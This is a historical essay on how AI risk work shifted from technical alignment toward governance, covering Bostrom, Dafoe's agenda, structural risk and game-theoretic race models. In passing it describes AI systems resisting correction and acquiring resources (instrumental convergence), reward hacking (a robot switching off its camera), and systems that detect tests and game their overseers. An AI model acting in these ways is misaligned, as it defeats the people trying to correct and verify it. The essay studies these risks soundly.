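# How AI risk strategy turned from technical alignment toward governance and coordination, 2016–2022

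## AI risk strategy around 2016

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) developed at the margins of philosophy and computer science. Until about 2016, most of it addressed the technical problem of how to design a machine that is more capable than people but still does what they want. Over the next six years, many of the researchers and funders involved came to believe that even a good solution would leave much of the danger in place. Companies and governments would have to adopt the solution, often while competing with each other, and the world would then contain many AI systems, perhaps with conflicting purposes. In the shift called the governance turn, attention, people and money moved toward AI governance, which means both the norms, institutions and decisions that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them.

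### The fear

The worry was about machines much smarter than people. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good noticed in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdid people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

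In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom collected years of scattered arguments in his book *Superintelligence*. He used the word for an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every area. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Much of its case rests on two claims about goals, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, identified as critical. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have sensible goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that, whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it stays in existence, keeps its goals unchanged, improves itself and acquires resources. If both are true, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take what people need and to stop them from correcting it.

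Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns the Earth into a factory for them. Limiting the goal to exactly one million paperclips does not obviously help, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep recounting, with as much equipment as it can get.

Burden et al. summarize the argument of that period in three steps. First, sudden progress produces a single goal-directed system able to dominate the world. Second, almost any goal it might have leads to catastrophe. Third, building it therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful. The risk is existential, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects.

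*What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a 2014 set of slides by the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey, describes a disaster that involves no malice. Someone accidentally misuses very powerful planning, which causes side effects on a global scale. Dewey argued that such an accident becomes likely over many uses. Improving the design is the natural remedy if the danger is a design accident.

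### The organisations and their research

Technical alignment is research on getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what the people responsible for it want. Few organisations worked on it in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI; it later switched to safety research and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Two companies openly aimed to build general-purpose AI and also employed people who worried about it. These were DeepMind, a London firm that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in San Francisco at the end of 2015. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, was beginning to fund a growing share of the research.

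AI risk was still a slightly disreputable subject. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe, a political scientist who later led the governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, tells a story about a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Neither had known that the other was interested in the subject.

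MIRI's approach was the more abstract of the two main research programmes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes. They did not trust testing to answer these questions. In one of their examples, a search algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger shortcuts, so before anyone relied on a design, they wanted a theory of why it would behave well.

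The other programme began with the machine learning of the time, meaning programs that learn from data or from trial and error. In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the field a respectable research agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

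The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the measure of success that the system tries to maximise. A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no reason to avoid a vase in its path (a negative side effect). A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its own camera (reward hacking). In other cases, the designer has a reliable way to judge behaviour but cannot use it often, a problem Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. The robot could ask the office staff about every object before throwing it out, but that would be impractical, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and stray phones are not. Finally, learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

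*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately broke with the tone of *Superintelligence*. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative. Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI by that August, was more polite in an interview that Conn (2016) hosted for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were building. MIRI moved partway toward this approach that year, when Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems.

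Despite their differences, both programmes were meant for designers who wanted to build safe systems but did not yet know how. Amodei and colleagues gave policy one line in a list of related topics that also included privacy and fairness. They described it as predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning.

### The default strategy

The plan that went with this research was to find a technical solution and make sure the first careful project used it. This description is partly a reconstruction, because writers seldom stated the plan so directly and the people involved did not all hold the same version of it. But the reasoning behind it was explicit well before 2014. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared strategies that need a majority of people to cooperate with "local" ones, which need only enough talent, will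 and money in one place. He judged local strategies to be ordinarily more plausible. He argued that political movements take years of effort and usually fail, and that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is much easier than changing world politics.

A local strategy has to cover what happens after the first success. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, modeled the problem by supposing that each AI project carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of surviving *n* projects is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. With an illustrative *p* of 5 percent, humanity survives twenty projects about 36 percent of the time. One safe project therefore achieves little unless something also ends the run of risky projects. Dewey considered four ways to end it: international coordination, an AI that prevents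 further risky projects on its own authority, a project that uses its AI to gain the power to prevent them, and some other decisive technological advantage. Under the default strategy, the aligned AI would prevent further risky projects, either by itself or under its makers' direction.

So the strategy depended on more than a solution to alignment. It had four further premises:

1. One developer, or a handful, will determine the outcome.
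2. Those developers will want the technical solution.
3. They will have time to use it.
4. An aligned system is enough for a good outcome.

A single developer might matter so much because the intelligence explosion was expected to be fast. Bostrom argued that one project could get far enough ahead to achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale. Brundage's review collects some early doubts. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence consisted of many useful mental modules, with no one place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outgrow the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studied the history of technological progress, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the money spent on a technology and how fast it improved afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit how intelligent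 machines could become, as it perhaps had with brains.

Burden et al. think that the case for existential risk survives without sudden progress, and they may well be right. The strategy of relying on one laboratory to build a safe system is more fragile, because if progress is gradual, rivals stay close behind the leader, and its safe design does not make their systems safe. Dafoe and others later directly disputed the premise that one laboratory would determine the outcome. They argued that many companies, governments and publics would shape it, so alignment was one part of a larger governance problem.

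It seemed reasonable to expect developers to want a solution to the alignment problem, since a misaligned superintelligence would destroy them along with everyone else. This expectation assumed that they believed in the danger and that the safe design was not too burdensome for them to choose. Dewey had already acknowledged that many projects might be unable or unwilling to make the necessary investment. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, treated motivating AI developers as a separate social challenge in a field that mainly rewarded capability. The later argument against this expectation is based on the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

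Soares and Fallenstein, researchers at MIRI, warned that people might build powerful AI long before they had the tools to use it safely, and noted that far more effort was going into capability than into alignment. They proposed starting the theoretical work early, which helps if the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Later arguments about race dynamics held that the gains from being ahead can lead developers to skimp on safety even when they know what to do.

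Whether an aligned system is enough for a good outcome depends a good deal on how "aligned" is defined. Soares and Fallenstein used the word for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues *beneficial* goals. If such a system is also powerful enough to prevail, a good outcome nearly follows from the definition. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, such as a person, a company or all of humanity. This is closer to how most people now use the word, but it means that a system can be perfectly aligned with a reckless owner, and that two aligned systems can serve owners who are at war. The later argument against the premise that an aligned system is enough concerns structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Hammond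 et al. (2025) give a recent version in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which classifies the ways many interacting AI systems can fail as miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

### Governance ideas before 2016

None of these objections would have surprised Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on strategy. *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 instalment of an online reading group on the book, summarises the book's pages on collaboration, which describe a race in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress and a fairer division of the benefits, and he saw an advantage in starting early, before anyone knows who stands to gain most. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service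 of widely shared ideals.

The book offered few ideas about how to bring any of this about. Brundage, who would later work on AI policy at OpenAI, found these chapters lucid but abstract. For instance, Bostrom mentioned that AI companies might invest in one another to share the gains, but he didn't suggest how to get competing firms to do it.

Other writers had listed possible responses to AI risk. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early series on strategy by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, included both forming a team to build a safe AI and differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed proposals for what society could do as well as for how to design AI systems.

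Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a long list of possible projects. Its long-term priorities are almost all technical and fill about a dozen pages, while the closing part on policy and collaboration takes up one. That page includes the question of whether monitoring should focus on software, hardware, projects or individuals, and a proposal to judge policies partly by whether anyone could verify compliance. Verification and control of hardware later became two of the main tools of the governance turn, but in 2015 hardly anyone was working on them.

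The change after 2016 was therefore one of emphasis, and the people closest to it saw strategy work as catching up with technical work after a late start. At the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held in early 2017 at Asilomar in California, several participants remarked that work on AI strategy was about where technical safety had been two years before. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that both kinds of work grew out of the same concern about advanced AI. In his account, AI researchers acted first because they were close enough to the technology to see the problem early, and they took up the part they knew how to study. Social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology and came to the problem later.

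## Technical alignment as one part of a larger governance problem

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, gave social scientists who had come late to the subject a research agenda of about fifty pages, which he had first drafted in July 2017. He divided the work of making advanced AI beneficial into AI safety, which covers the technical side, and AI governance, which covers the rest. AI governance aims to raise the odds that the people who build and use AI have the goals, incentives, time, training and resources to do it well.

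Dafoe's agenda opens with a scenario familiar to readers of *Superintelligence*, in which a leading laboratory comes to believe that a big push could produce superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. The default strategy is to have a safe design ready by then. Dafoe asked what else the world would need: advice for the laboratory and for governments, a plan for deployment, an arrangement to keep firms and countries from racing, and a way to reassure groups that might otherwise act out of fear.

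"AI Governance: A Research Agenda" sorts the research into three clusters and compares them to the problems of building a city. Studying the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in each other's way. Ideal governance is like the master plan. Technical safety, which MIRI's researchers had treated as most of the problem in 2014, is one of nine numbered topics and falls within the first cluster.

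### Four sources of catastrophe

The case for the wider map rests on a list of ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

1. **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, social manipulation, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could move power from the public to its leaders. Dictators have needed soldiers who were willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.
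2. **Great-power war.** AI could make it very advantageous to strike first, or shift power so fast that the losing side would rather fight now. It could also speed up a crisis until nobody can manage it.
3. **Misaligned systems.** Broadly superhuman AI that does not fully share human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss.
4. **Value erosion from competition.** Even if humanity escapes the rest, each actor may repeatedly have to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what keeps it competitive.

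Value erosion is the least familiar of these. In *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe (2022) suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding values such as privacy, equality and sustainability. He feared that in the long run competition would push the future toward whatever is most adaptive, whether or not it is good for anyone.

Technical alignment directly addresses only the danger from misaligned systems. It could even make totalitarianism more robust, because a surveillance system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a dictator. Its indirect benefits might still be large. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe said that well-built AI could greatly reduce other existential risks. Dafoe also gave no probabilities for the four dangers on his list, so someone who thinks misalignment makes up nine-tenths of the total risk can accept the whole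 list and keep doing technical work.

### Harm without an accident or a villain

Great-power war is an unusual entry in a list of AI risks because AI could contribute to it while working as intended. Dafoe's agenda covers this kind of danger in a single paragraph, as "AI systemic risks". The lasting term, "structural risk", comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

Writers on AI risk usually divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to fixing one system or stopping one person. But another person under the same pressures would often have done much the same. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

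Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

Nuclear deterrence is the corresponding case for AI. It depends on each side being confident that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Suppose one country builds an AI system that combines data from many sensors and becomes very good at finding the other's submarines and missiles. Even if the system makes no mistakes and the first country has no plan to attack, the second cannot be sure of the first's intentions. In a crisis, the second country has a reason to escalate before it loses its weapons, and the first, knowing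 this, has a reason to move even earlier, so the system could lead to war even if neither side uses AI to fight it.

Alignment research would not prevent this war, because a more reliable system would find the submarines more reliably. Limits on tracking that both countries could verify might help, as might forces that are harder to find. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. The scenario's importance for existential risk also depends on how bad the worst wars could be, because a war can kill a great many people without ending humanity's prospects. Dafoe had told his Boston audience that most of the expected harm from war comes from wars that kill a billion people or more. No such war has happened, so he was extrapolating from the sizes of smaller ones.

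Structure also affects how people build AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that more and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

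The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, which makes structural risk awkward as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, addresses this problem by treating structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One of the two writers later commented that sorting risks into the three categories mostly added confusion, since failures often come from a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

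The word "structural" can also make people seem less responsible than they are. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* (2023) that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no one in particular was at fault. Engineers who switch off a brake have still made a choice, even if their employer gave them an incentive to do it.

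### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, approached the same gap from economics and distinguished two meanings of "aligned". A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how this affects others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned, even though the software could be identical in both cases. Social alignment depends on whether anyone takes account of externalities, the effects on people who never agreed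 to them and receive no compensation. Better technical methods would help in the first case, but the second needs a law, a tax or pressure from customers.

A perfectly altruistic operator would close the gap, but Korinek and Balwit noted that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator. It is also hard to determine what society wants. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable-looking conditions, the only way of combining people's rankings that always gives society a complete and consistent ranking is to let one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore settled for a partial ranking. Society may agree that option A beats both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people agree on.

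That part generally shrinks as the group grows. A military AI could suit everyone in the country that built it and be a menace to everyone else. For humanity as a whole, the examples of near-universal agreement are quite basic, such as enough safety to avoid extinction. (Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, pressed a related worry about what happens when many systems each serve their own operators.)

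Korinek and Balwit wanted society to impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. This could make some rules easier to enforce, since one lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than many loan officers. But a norm for an AI system is useful only if somebody knows how to make the system follow it. This kind of governance therefore depends on technical alignment, which makes the two hard to treat as separate jobs.

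### What policy would have to achieve

If society's goals matter, someone has to describe them without first settling every political argument. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), begun in 2016, tried to do this by describing directions of change. If a person now gives economic equality some weight *X*, then in the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence, that person should give it a new weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). If *f* has a similar shape for people with very different starting points, they can agree on which way policy should move while disagreeing about where it should end up. The paper called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns a direction to every point in a space.

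Their example is generosity. They estimated that a basic income of $40,000 for everyone alive would take 5 percent of world output if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, which is about six doublings. Someone who opposes such a scheme today because of its cost would have much less reason to oppose it then. In a world that rich, it matters a great deal that the powerful are at least slightly generous, and less whether they are very generous.

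Bostrom and colleagues grouped the resulting desiderata under efficiency, allocation, population and process. They wanted everyone exposed to the risk to share in the benefits, including people who have never heard of AI. They also wanted to prevent the mistreatment of any digital minds that turn out to be sentient, and to have institutions that can act quickly. AI safety is one item under efficiency, and it is only partly technical, because it requires both affordable techniques and conditions that encourage developers to use the best ones available.

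Another item, "conditional stabilization", means that somebody must be able to intervene if the world would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. These tools would also be useful to a totalitarian regime. In the agenda, Dafoe recognised that surveillance could serve both purposes, and he hoped that cryptography might allow monitoring that preserves privacy. Still, anyone who adopts this broader view of the problem has to worry about dangers that governance itself could create.

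### Are the right institutions necessary and sufficient?

Dafoe's strongest claim in the agenda is that building the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary ..." for dealing adequately with the risks. Without them, he thought, doing so might take a technical miracle. He reasoned that institutions are the usual remedy for externalities, and he treated all four sources of catastrophe as externalities because the people responsible for a development do not bear all of the harm, which may spill across borders and generations.

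If nobody can find a way to make superhuman AI safe, institutions are sufficient only if they stop everyone from building it. When an audience member in Boston asked Dafoe whether humanity should simply not build AI, he replied that stopping progress was politically infeasible. His claim that institutions could be sufficient therefore also assumes that people can find a safe method if they have enough time and care.

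Earlier in the talk, Dafoe had offered a plausible conjecture that alignment might not be very hard if developers have time to test the finished system, much as companies test a drug, and almost impossible if they do not. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends. Dafoe's agenda lists the possibility that an intelligent system will model and game its overseers, so that tests may not be enough. It also allows that safe superintelligence could be as hard as landing on the Moon without a test launch. If so, patient and well-meaning institutions could still fail. Defining "the right institutions" as whichever ones would work, including one that could enforce a permanent ban, would rescue the claim that they are enough, but the claim would then give no guidance.

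The claim that institutions are necessary is stronger. Misalignment alone might require little from them. If a safe method were almost no harder to use than an unsafe one, most developers would have selfish reasons to use it, and Dafoe accepted that the world could then manage without radical new institutions. But such a method would not address the system that finds submarines, the dictator's weapons or the indifferent Mark. The default strategy would leave these dangers to the makers of the first aligned system. They would then be a world government, and whether they governed well would be a question about institutions.

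How much anyone should disagree with this claim depends on what counts as an institution. Hardly anyone thinks that AI would go well with no norms or laws at all. The claim is more contentious if it means that the world needs powerful new global bodies. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe made a narrower and more defensible claim than the agenda's. He wrote that such bodies "ultimately may be required" to avoid the greatest risks of great-power competition, and that building them would be a challenge without historical parallel.

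### Governance as a support for alignment

A person can accept most of these arguments and still put alignment at the centre. On this view, governance supports technical researchers by giving them time and funding and by getting developers to adopt their results. Aligned AI then helps with war, tyranny and the other problems. Parts of Dafoe's agenda fit this view well, such as making sure that builders have the time, incentives and resources to do a good job. But his list of catastrophes supports treating alignment as one part of a larger governance problem.

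Research priorities depend on how governance relates to alignment. If governance exists to support alignment, research on races between laboratories is useful, but research on inequality or nuclear submarines is mostly a distraction. Research on those two topics is close to central if alignment is only one part of a larger governance problem.

Failures are one source of evidence about whether the shortage is in technical knowledge or in governance. If developers try hard to make systems safe and do not know how, the shortage is technical. If they leave known safeguards unused, or if systems do harm while working exactly as their operators want, the shortage is in governance. The Uber crash is evidence of a governance problem because Uber's engineers had switched off a working automatic braking system. It is rather weak evidence about superintelligence, since nobody has shown that a comparable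 safeguard will exist there.

The number of serious competitors matters too. A single developer with a long lead would favour the view that governance supports technical alignment. Several developers close together would favour the view that alignment is one part of a larger governance problem, especially if their systems served rival governments. The effect of fairly well-aligned systems on international politics would also be informative. Alignment would reduce more of Dafoe's four dangers than it appears to if these systems helped rivals check agreements and calm crises, but fewer if governments mainly used them to find each other's submarines.

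Knowing for certain what a good outcome requires would not settle what the next researcher should work on. Suppose it requires both a safe method and a world that uses the method well, with a 20 percent chance of finding the method and an 80 percent chance that the world uses it well once it is found. The chance of a good outcome is then 16 percent. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points adds eight points to the total, while raising the second by ten adds only two. If the starting figures were reversed, raising the second would add more. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because developers are more likely to find a safe method in a world that gives them time to be careful.

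## Why competition could defeat a known safety method

A developer with a safe design may need time to implement it, and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Dafoe thought misalignment was likely to be a much greater danger if laboratories or countries were racing, because safety measures plausibly take time and resources. He cited *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

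### A race in which every team could be safe

Armstrong and colleagues imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

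A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* reflects how much skill counts. When it is large, teams are usually far apart in skill, so skimping on safety does little to improve a team's chances of winning.

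Every team in the model has a safety method. If all of them chose full safety (*s* = 1), the most capable team would win and there would be no disaster. The danger comes entirely from the teams' choices, so the model bears directly on the default strategy's premise that developers will want the technical solution once it exists.

### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a level just below *s* − *D*, and since its AI then works with about that probability, overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* in that case, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

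*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader's payoff is *s*, so it chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race. At equilibrium, where neither team has a reason to change its choice, that level is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.4, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less it chooses complete safety. When enmity is 0.5, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, which is worth no more to it than staying behind (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and would prefer that to the 0.25 it gets from losing, so the leader's extra caution would let a less careful team win.

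An enmity of 1 is a strong assumption. If the disaster is human extinction, it means that a company considers a competitor's working AI as bad as everyone dying. Hostile governments might come closer to thinking this than companies do. Among teams that only mildly dislike losing, a small lead is enough to make the race safe.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three information conditions. Either no team knows any capability, including its own, or each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Complete ignorance sounds odd, but they thought it was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had and had little idea how hard AI would be. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

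| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, partly because the runner-up in a crowded field tends to be closer to the leader. However, when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only weak teams cut corners. A weak team is less likely to win against many others, so adding teams lowers the risk if capability matters enough.

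Ignorance is the safest condition because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. Which of the other two conditions is safer varies. If enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know about one another than for each to know only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing in some situations and more secrecy in others, and noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They were more confident about encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims.

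In the model, the race happens once, the teams can't make binding promises, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Real companies have customers, courts and regulators, so the model alone does not show that they would behave as the teams do.

### Why a company's usual incentives may be weak

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, treated the AI race as market competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They observed that in most industries, a firm that sells dangerous products loses customers, pays damages or breaks the law. They expected each of these pressures to be weaker for AI.

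Customers can avoid unsafe products only if they can recognise them. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, and buyers of a neural network can't easily judge its safety either, since even its developers struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if one of the failures is irreversible.

Liability works badly when the harm is widely spread or very large. A biased risk score hurts the defendant, but the customer is the court. If AI makes people trust less of what they read online, no single company is clearly responsible. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and a firm that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

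Few regulations dealt specifically with AI in 2019. Askell and colleagues expected good ones to be hard to write, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies could move abroad. They added that a sudden leap in progress might give a company so much power over its competitors that it hardly needed to satisfy customers.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that companies in older industries bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together set a minimum standard of safety, and companies compete above it. On this account, competition in AI is dangerous mainly because AI lacks such a minimum. Askell and colleagues also allowed that rushing may be a bad strategy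 for reasons that nobody has identified and that would protect AI too.

The comparison was still in use in June 2026, when Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likened AI to cars, airplanes and drugs and asked for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Without a minimum safety standard, safety becomes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. One company cuts its testing to get ahead, and the others cut theirs to keep up. Their ranking stays roughly the same, but their systems are riskier. In the worst case, this continues until the winner barely benefits from winning.

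Some collective action problems are good for the public. A price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted companies to cooperate on a minimum investment in safety while still competing over everything else.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

To see what would make such cooperation more likely, Askell and colleagues used a simple game between two companies. A company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

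*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes make this more likely to hold:

1. High trust: the company is more confident that the other will cooperate (*p* rises).
2. Shared upside: both gain more from being careful together (*a* rises).
3. Low exposure: a company loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one (*b* rises).
4. Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the other's care (*c* falls).
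5. Shared downside: both do worse if both cut corners (*d* falls).

As an invented example, let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the other company does, which is the prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust helps. Suppose the companies share their safety research, so that skipping it saves less time and *c* falls to 2. Being careful is then the better choice if *p* is above one half. If customers also pay a little extra for a safe product, which raises *b* to 0.5, the threshold drops to one third. A regulator could do more by fining anyone who cuts corners. A fine of 2 in the original game lowers both *c* and *d* by 2, which makes being careful the better choice at any level of trust.

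Askell and colleagues thought the one-round game was, if anything, too pessimistic, because real companies interact repeatedly and can punish each other for breaking an agreement. Very rapid progress would weaken this deterrent by leaving few rounds to play. They also pointed out that companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety unintentionally, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement.

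They suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing safety research jointly, opening more of AI development to outsiders, and rewarding high standards. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success was an early attempt at this kind of cooperation. Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because the nuclear body is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

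### Whether AI development is a race

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they were analysing pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Moving first may not bring one, because a company that arrives later can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and see what the rules will be. Some business scholars think that late arrivals often do better. An essay in Lawfare argued that AI products show few network effects, which can keep a leader ahead because they make a product more useful as more people use it.

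*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) described two ways military AI could develop. Commercial AI might spread into armed forces so quickly that pioneers gain little, or it might be so hard to adapt for military use that the United States and China pull further ahead. Developers could race in either case, because they only have to believe that moving first would give them an advantage.

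Safety also has to cost speed. In the 2013 model, a unit of safety costs exactly a unit of capability, which is a convenience and not an estimate. Askell and colleagues needed only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety speeds up development less than money spent elsewhere. That is easy to accept for some work, such as months of testing before a release, and less obvious for work that also makes the product more useful. (How large the cost is, and whether developers would pay it, is the question of the alignment tax.)

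An essay in Time examined the other side of the trade-off, the value of speed. Someone can win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. Whether rushing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how rivals respond. The 2013 model has the same implication when enmity is low, because the follower then has little reason to overtake. Developers who race anyway may be misjudging the danger, or may fear losing more than an outsider would.

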